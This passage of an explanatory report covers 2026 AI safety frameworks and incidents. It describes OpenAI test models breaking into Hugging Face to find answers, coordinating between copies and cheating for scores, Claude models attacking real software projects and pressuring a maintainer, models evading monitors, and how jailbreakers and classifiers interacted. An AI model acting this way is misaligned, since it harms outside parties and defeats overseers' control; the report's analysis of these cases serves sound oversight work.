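OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI probably did not meet its own requirement.

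No public ruling appears to have settled the matter by early December 2026. In February, the California attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project accused OpenAI again in September, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

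### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its products. It had tried to keep them off the internet, but they gained access and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

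Most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Nobody had instructed either model to attack Hugging Face. One copy wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but kept looking for reasons to continue.

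Hacking skill was only part of the cause of the incident. OpenAI found that the models also tended to cheat for higher scores and rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test included 198 problems that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems the models discussed with each other during the incident.

OpenAI had set up copies of a model to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages, share discoveries and divide up the work. One copy could continue where another had stopped, and some adopted goals from others. Together, the copies could do more than any single copy, so a test of one copy would have underestimated the danger.

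Much of the effort was also pointless. Most of the copies already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found them.

OpenAI missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. An OpenAI alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

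The incident undermined the argument OpenAI had made in February. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, so both conditions in its own reading of the framework now seemed to be met. The company could still argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework does not clearly define.

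In November, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over this incident. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the office accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and the case has only recently begun.

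### The training pause and the new monitoring

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let work resume one workload at a time. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

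OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September.

The new requirements include stronger isolation for any system that runs code written by a model. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a model that breaks into one system does not also gain access to the internet or other internal networks. This addresses combinations of capabilities because a model has to succeed several times in a row to get out, and each attempt is another chance to catch it.

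OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

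This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies considerably between tasks. The percentage is relative to the compute used by those models, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule depends on overall ability, not on the model's rating in a particular domain, so it could cover a model that, like Model C, had reached no threshold. OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after finding that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

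### Two routes to harm for Astra

Astra's cybersecurity safeguards had to cover misuse of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Unauthorised actions can occur inside the company as well as in its products, so the safeguards had to work during development too.

OpenAI tested misuse and unauthorised actions separately. To test for misuse, it used prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One test for unauthorised actions began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action the model had tried to take. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

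A model can cause harm by acting outside its instructions or by helping someone who intends harm, and good results on one of these risks are weak evidence about the other. For example, a model that faithfully stays within its instructions may be very useful to a criminal who writes them.

If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in OpenAI's API the task stops.

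OpenAI believes the safeguards its products had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is more encouraging for customers than for testing, because developers remove safeguards to measure a model's capabilities, so the version they test is often the most dangerous one.

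### Anthropic's incidents

In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

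Unlike OpenAI's models, these did not have to break out to reach the internet. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

A fifth case, from a July test by the UK's AISI, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes a replay of the scenario in which AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The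 attack rate did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

Escape took skill in OpenAI's incident, but in Anthropic's cases an open connection made escape unnecessary. A rating for hacking or autonomy would not have revealed that configuration error. Any assessment of combined risk should therefore include a model's access, which a developer can usually change faster than the model's abilities.

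### A domain, a multiplier or a matter of propensity?

Developers could treat autonomy as a risk domain with its own thresholds. They would then have to test it and publish a result, which might have resolved much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI objects that it does not yet have good enough tests. Another problem is that autonomy does no harm without some other dangerous ability, so a model that could process expense claims for a week without supervision might get a High rating and safeguards it didn't need.

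A developer could treat autonomy as a multiplier, requiring more protection as autonomy increases, but only for models with substantial ability in a dangerous domain. The effect of autonomy can be large in long attacks. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, and a model completes each one 98% of the time. If errors are independent and the model cannot retry failed steps, it finishes the attack about 36% of the time. Raising the success rate per step to 99.5% more than doubles its chance of finishing, to about 78%, even if it has learned no new hacking techniques.

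Combining scores from different domains can count the same capability twice. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity already refer to attacks that a model automates or carries out without help, so a high score may reflect autonomy as well as hacking skill. Multiplying that score by a separate autonomy score would then exaggerate the danger. A developer could reduce this problem by measuring how much worse the model does when it has to complete a whole attack instead of its separate parts.

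The case for focusing on propensity is that customers want models that can work alone, and the danger from misalignment comes from what a model does with that freedom. Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it never attacked the decoys that Sol often tried to exploit. Developers who looked only at ability would conclude that Astra was more likely than Sol to cause an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

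A model's own propensities matter less for misuse because the user supplies the harmful intention, so the multiplier is the better guide. For misalignment, a developer needs to consider both, because a rare tendency to exceed instructions matters more in a model that can act on it for days.

Propensity is also the hardest of these to measure reliably. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replayed scenario, but their outputs also more often identified the scenario as a test. The drop in attacks may reflect better behaviour, or it may be partly due to the models detecting the test.

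## Judging a model's overall risk instead of assigning it a level

Hacking skill, autonomy, propensity and access all affect how dangerous a model is, and a rating in one domain cannot cover all four. Anthropic now tries to weigh them together. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular Risk Reports, in which it explains how likely it thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe, given what they can do and what protections are in place. The policy still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic no longer uses them to assign models a numbered safety level.

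### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's old policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, instead has two lists of protections. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do. The second, more ambitious list matches capabilities to the protections that Anthropic believes would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic recommends the second list but does not promise to carry it out alone.

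The AI Safety Levels lost their central role. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. It considered making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 and continued to improve them.

The Risk Reports deal with four threat models, which are accounts of how a catastrophe could come about.

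| Threat model | What Anthropic looks for |
|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely |
| Automated research | AI doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | A model significantly helps people with basic technical knowledge make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
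| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | A model significantly helps capable teams create weapons worse than any past catastrophe |

The policy still has no threshold for hacking, which Anthropic assesses separately using tiers. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was getting close to the second tier, which covers fully autonomous operations with new attack methods. It decided to apply safeguards as if the model had reached that tier.

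Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report explains how the threats, the models' capabilities and the protections fit together, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. It also has to describe any gap between Anthropic's protections and those the company recommends for the industry. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding public goals for improving the protections.

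### Changes to the thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy three times in the next three months. Version 3.1, issued in April, clarified the threshold for AI research. The original wording referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. This could have meant that researchers get twice as much done or that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, and Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

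That is probably the harder condition to meet. Suppose half of each year's progress comes from research and half from more computing power. If researchers became twice as productive and the growth in computing power stayed the same, total progress would rise by only 50%. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but a reader who had assumed the other meaning would now expect models to cross the threshold later.

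Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3, issued on 26 May, changed the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, the earlier wording described weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". To meet that earlier threshold, a model had to significantly help an attacker, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, create and use such a weapon.

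Anthropic's later assessments focus on whether a model could replace the rare experts that a weapons project would need. Nobody can measure the damage from a weapon that does not exist, but specialists can judge a model's expertise by comparing its work with their own.

### From capability to remaining risk

For each threat, the company starts with a route to harm, then considers what the model could contribute, how likely someone is to attempt the harm (or the model is to act on its own), and how often the safeguards would fail.

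A calculation with invented numbers shows why a model can cross a threshold and still pose little risk. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to produce a biological weapon with a model's help, and each would have a 0.1% chance of success without it. A model crosses the threshold if it could raise that chance to 1% when nothing stops it from helping.

| Model | Chance of success with its full help | Attempts to get help that safeguards stop | Extra successful attacks |
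|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold, no safeguards | 1% | None | One every 11 years |
| At the threshold, strong safeguards | 1% | 95% | One every 220 years |
| Below the threshold, no safeguards | 0.3% | None | One every 50 years |

The model with strong safeguards is the safest of the three even though it has reached the threshold. A developer who looked only at capability would have ranked the weaker model as safer. Developers still have to judge whether one attack in 220 years is low risk, since a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

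The result depends heavily on the figure for safeguards, which a developer can get wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a mistake. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report before it had noticed the gap.

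The classifiers stopped none of the attempts in those conversations. The error may have added little danger, since contractors are presumably easier to identify than anonymous customers, but it affected the known-weapons threat, where Anthropic's case for low risk relies most on safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic's assessment of this threat became less favourable after the company found the error.

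### Known and novel biological weapons

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. These judgments are compatible because the thresholds concern different attackers. A model can greatly help someone who knows only the basics but add little to an expert team's work.

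Anthropic can no longer rule out CB-1 with quick tests, because its models now pass most of them. It doesn't regard those results as strong evidence of high risk and calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials could narrow the uncertainty, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. In practice, the company assumes that its strongest models can help with known weapons and relies on safeguards to keep the risk down. In *CB Threat Models*, it rates the risk from this threat as "very low but not negligible".

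The case against CB-2 rests on weaknesses experts find in the models' work. Claude Mythos Preview was poor at judging how complex an experiment needed to be. When biologists assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, they generally agreed that it could do most steps of a project but left narrow gaps. Some considered it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, but none thought it was a world-leading expert.

Test scores for Mythos 5.1 were mostly a little higher than the best results from earlier Claude models:

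| Test | Best earlier Claude score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing biological data | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Protein design | 42% | 46% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 67% | 70% |
| Understanding laboratory protocols | 80% | 77% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 still made too many hard-to-catch mistakes to qualify as CB-2. It was not very confident in this conclusion and applied strong biological safeguards anyway, as it had for Mythos 5. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these safeguards were so strong because trials of how much the models help people had produced concerning results and because the company had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

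Safeguards can also get weaker without changing a model's capability rating, but a risk assessment can take this into account. In tests of longer conversations about biological weapons through Anthropic's API, the share of safe responses fell from 94% for Claude Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1, the more widely available version of Mythos 5.1. The drop was much smaller in the company's own app, from 92% to 89%.

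In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Modest changes from one model to the next are reassuring only if dangerous ability also grows gradually. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that such a jump would be harder to recognise in biology than in hacking, where the warning signs were relatively clear.

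### Do missing tests favour "not crossed"?

Developers can safely test only parts of the process of making a biological weapon, and this can bias the verdict even if everyone involved is honest. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but only has to point to one step where the model fails, or that nobody has tested, to conclude that it hasn't.

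The problem is especially serious for CB-2 because the attackers it describes may be experts. A narrow gap in a model's work would stop a novice, but a skilled team might fill it within days. Gaps are therefore weak evidence that the model would not help such a team. Anthropic would need to show that the team would also struggle to fill them.

Anthropic chose to protect Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 against CB-2 misuse, which limits the practical effect of any bias. But no rule required this, so the company could choose differently next time. Its old policy placed the burden of proof on the opposite side.

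Developers could correct the bias by adding warning levels below the threshold, tied to results they can measure. For example, a company could commit to stronger safeguards if a model halved the time participants in a trial needed for a difficult step, or if experts rarely had to correct its plans. The missing parts of the process would then no longer count in the model's favour. But the levels would be hard to set, and a company might choose ones that its next model was unlikely to reach.

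### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Anthropic had trouble applying its AI research thresholds before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully replacing an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A junior researcher's job includes work that a company can't score automatically, such as noticing that a result looks wrong, understanding what a colleague meant and deciding what to try next. Once models do well on the tasks it can score, the company has to ask experienced people whether they could hand the rest of the job to the model. Their answers depend on how much they have used the model and what they would expect of a new colleague. Anthropic's staff also have an interest in the outcome, although they probably know the model's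 faults better than anyone outside the company.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it still published a Sabotage Risk Report on the misalignment risks it would have had to address if the model had crossed it. Anthropic had promised to do this when it launched Opus 4.5.

The first Risk Report, published later that month, argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR was also sceptical of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence.

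The threshold was even harder to rule out for later models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but saw it misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

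To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. This arrangement gives an evaluator more information than testing alone, but an important part of the evidence comes from the company it is assessing.

The new threshold depends on the speed of AI progress rather than on whether a model could replace a junior researcher, but it is not much easier to measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. If that work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the total time would have fallen by 26%, making research about 1.35 times as fast. This is well short of double, but Claude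 also speeds up work that people lead, and some of the work it leads might not have happened otherwise. The 26% estimate is therefore compatible with quite different rates of progress.

In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than before, partly because its best task-based tests were saturated. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR reached this view after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data.

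Outsiders can check only part of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it said much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

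### The argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misalignment in most detail. It considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, copying itself to outside computers and undermining decisions in a major government. It then divides misalignment into types, with a separate argument for each:

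| Type of misalignment | How likely it is to cause great harm | Whether protections would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known, from behaviour Anthropic has observed | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The report first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let a model deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic uses to assess and control it. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because finding no severe misalignment in tests and monitoring is good evidence that none exists if models cannot undermine those checks, but much weaker evidence if they can.

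Hidden abilities could also defeat several protections at once. If three independent checks each miss a tenth of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in a thousand would get past all three. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can evade every check, the overall chance of a dangerous action getting through rises to just over 5%, about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth check that the model could also evade would barely reduce it.

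Some evidence makes the claim about covert capabilities harder to defend. In its March review of the Sabotage Risk Report, METR (2026) raised the concern that a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence about its alignment. When Anthropic trained a version of Opus that cheated to earn rewards, the model still passed the company's automated alignment assessment, with a slightly better overall score. Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at completing a secret side task without a monitor catching it. On one such test, it succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 14% with it, both new highs, although it did worse than its predecessor on another. Anthropic decided this did not change its conclusion.

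The August report also disclosed problems in Anthropic's practices. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including agents that had unmonitored, unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

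Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the trading platform Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. The change therefore reflects lower confidence in those arguments more than a specific new danger.

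### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They gave less credit than Anthropic did to its safeguards and alignment training.

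They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had withheld from the public one, led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

What should happen next depends heavily on why the risk is low. Good safeguards may still work on a slightly stronger model, and a developer can improve them. Limited capability is only a temporary protection, because the company is working to make its models more capable. If METR is right that limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, each new model weakens that reason, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

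Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and these did not affect the conclusions.

### The loss of firm triggers

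Anthropic gave three main reasons for dropping its old commitments. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little about AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. In support of the last reason, it cited a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND considered security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible", and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

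The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 support the complaint about ambiguity. But the old policy had a workable answer, which was to apply the safeguards when in doubt, and Anthropic did this with Opus 4 at a reasonable burden. Anthropic was disappointed largely because other companies and governments did not act on uncertain findings. That is a good reason to stop relying on thresholds to build agreement, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to stop using them to constrain itself.

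A better argument is that a company acting alone would have difficulty meeting the higher requirements. If it promises security it cannot achieve, it must eventually stop developing stronger models or break its promise. Critics, however, saw the obligation to stop as an important part of the promise. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic has much more influence on the industry's safety standards if it remains among the leading developers.

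Amodei's argument about influence gives Anthropic a reason to continue when the evidence is unclear, which is when a firm trigger would be most useful. Version 3.1 confirms that the company may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but does not require it to. Anthropic has used some of this discretion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Those incidents were public and embarrassing, so Anthropic's response to them reveals little about how it would act on ambiguous evidence that only its own staff had seen.

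A firm trigger also gives outsiders something definite to check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a specific rule on GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the two sides disagreed about what the rule meant. Cotra points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is hard to check, and it did not bring a defined set of new safeguards, whereas a move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 would have.

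Outside review can partly make up for this loss. Anthropic describes the policy as requiring independent experts, in some circumstances, to examine a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Criticism can have an effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise its February report in line with METR's updated review. But Anthropic does not describe any requirement to strengthen its safeguards or delay a model if the reviewers find its argument inadequate.

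## The same model released with different safeguards

Anthropic assesses a model's risk together with its safeguards and users, so two releases of the same model can pose different risks. On 9 June 2026, the company released one model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners who defend critical software. According to their system card, the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

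Suppose three people ask for help turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. Someone using Anthropic's app gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a notice about the switch. A programmer using the company's API gets a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to answer instead. A vetted partner gets an answer from Mythos 5 itself. The model's rating is the same in all three cases, but the safeguards also depend on the user and the product.

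### How Fable reroutes requests

Fable 5 screens for hacking in two stages. A small detector called a probe checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether Fable can answer. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 responds instead if Fable is blocked.

Rerouting limits how much an attacker can gain. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did. However, on ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model may do some of the work before the switch.

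Fable 5 was also harder to misuse than Anthropic's weaker models. The company built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of simple hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their usual safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

Human testers had more success. Within a few hours, the UK's AISI found a way to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

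In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions related to weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, so Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range as "sometimes comically" broad. Fable 5 also rerouted requests suspected of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one.

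Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It also planned a version for biomedical researchers that would keep the cybersecurity safeguards but remove the biology and chemistry ones. The same weights would then be available in at least three forms.

None of these arrangements would restrict someone who stole the weights. Anthropic thought a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biology abilities.

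### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with limits on helping to build advanced AI models, for instance by designing the systems that train them. At first, users could not see these limits. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which said that Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective in these cases rather than switch to another model. It would do this by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

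Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called these hidden limits the damaging part of the release, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. By 11 June, it was sending flagged requests about AI development to an Opus model, as it did in the other restricted areas.

Visible limits are much better for researchers than secret ones. If Anthropic secretly weakens a model, someone who gets a poor result cannot tell whether the idea was bad, the model was incapable or the company had interfered. Anyone testing the model's abilities would have the same problem. Secrecy does make the limits harder to evade, because a user who sees a block can rephrase the request until it gets through. But it also gives all AI researchers, including the great majority whose work the limits would never affect,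 a reason to distrust the model's answers.

Anthropic set these limits out of concern that Mythos 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good protections, not because of a capability rating. It had judged the model to be below its threshold for automated research. The limits also served Anthropic's commercial interests, since its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

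### Changes after the launch

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards within weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

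Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the restrictions are so wide. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so it could release the model's other abilities sooner.

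In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology restrictions by updating the classifier, without changing the model. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, which made it more useful to doctors and students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

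Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again with identical weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. This is partly because the safeguards became more accurate and partly because Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which it had previously blocked. The model still isn't allowed to look for flaws in compiled programs, write attacks that exploit them or test a network by trying to break in.

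The company makes this distinction because defenders usually have the source code for their software, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The distinction is less helpful for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An attacker could use Fable 5.1 to find a flaw in that code and get help exploiting it elsewhere.

Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5.1 through two verification programmes. The programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants by the launch, while the one for cybersecurity was due to include the model later. Anthropic also offers all its enterprise customers indirect access through Claude Security, which uses the model to search a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest fixes for a person to review.

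### OpenAI's access levels for Astra

OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Astra with different restrictions for different users.

| Access | Who gets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Blocks high-risk biology and most help with developing cyberattacks |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted security organisations and professionals | Allows more defensive security work |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted life-science organisations | Allows some higher-risk biology for approved purposes |
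| Restricted | Accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk | Refuses most security work that could also help an attacker |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), also mentions Daybreak Red, a separate tier for authorised attacks.

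Daybreak Blue makes a large difference to what a security professional can do with Astra. OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded at writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show an attacker could use a flaw, and at red-teaming, in which a security team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
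|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With standard access, Astra completes less of this work than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it is better at hacking, but it completes more with Daybreak Blue. Both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws when they had Daybreak Blue.

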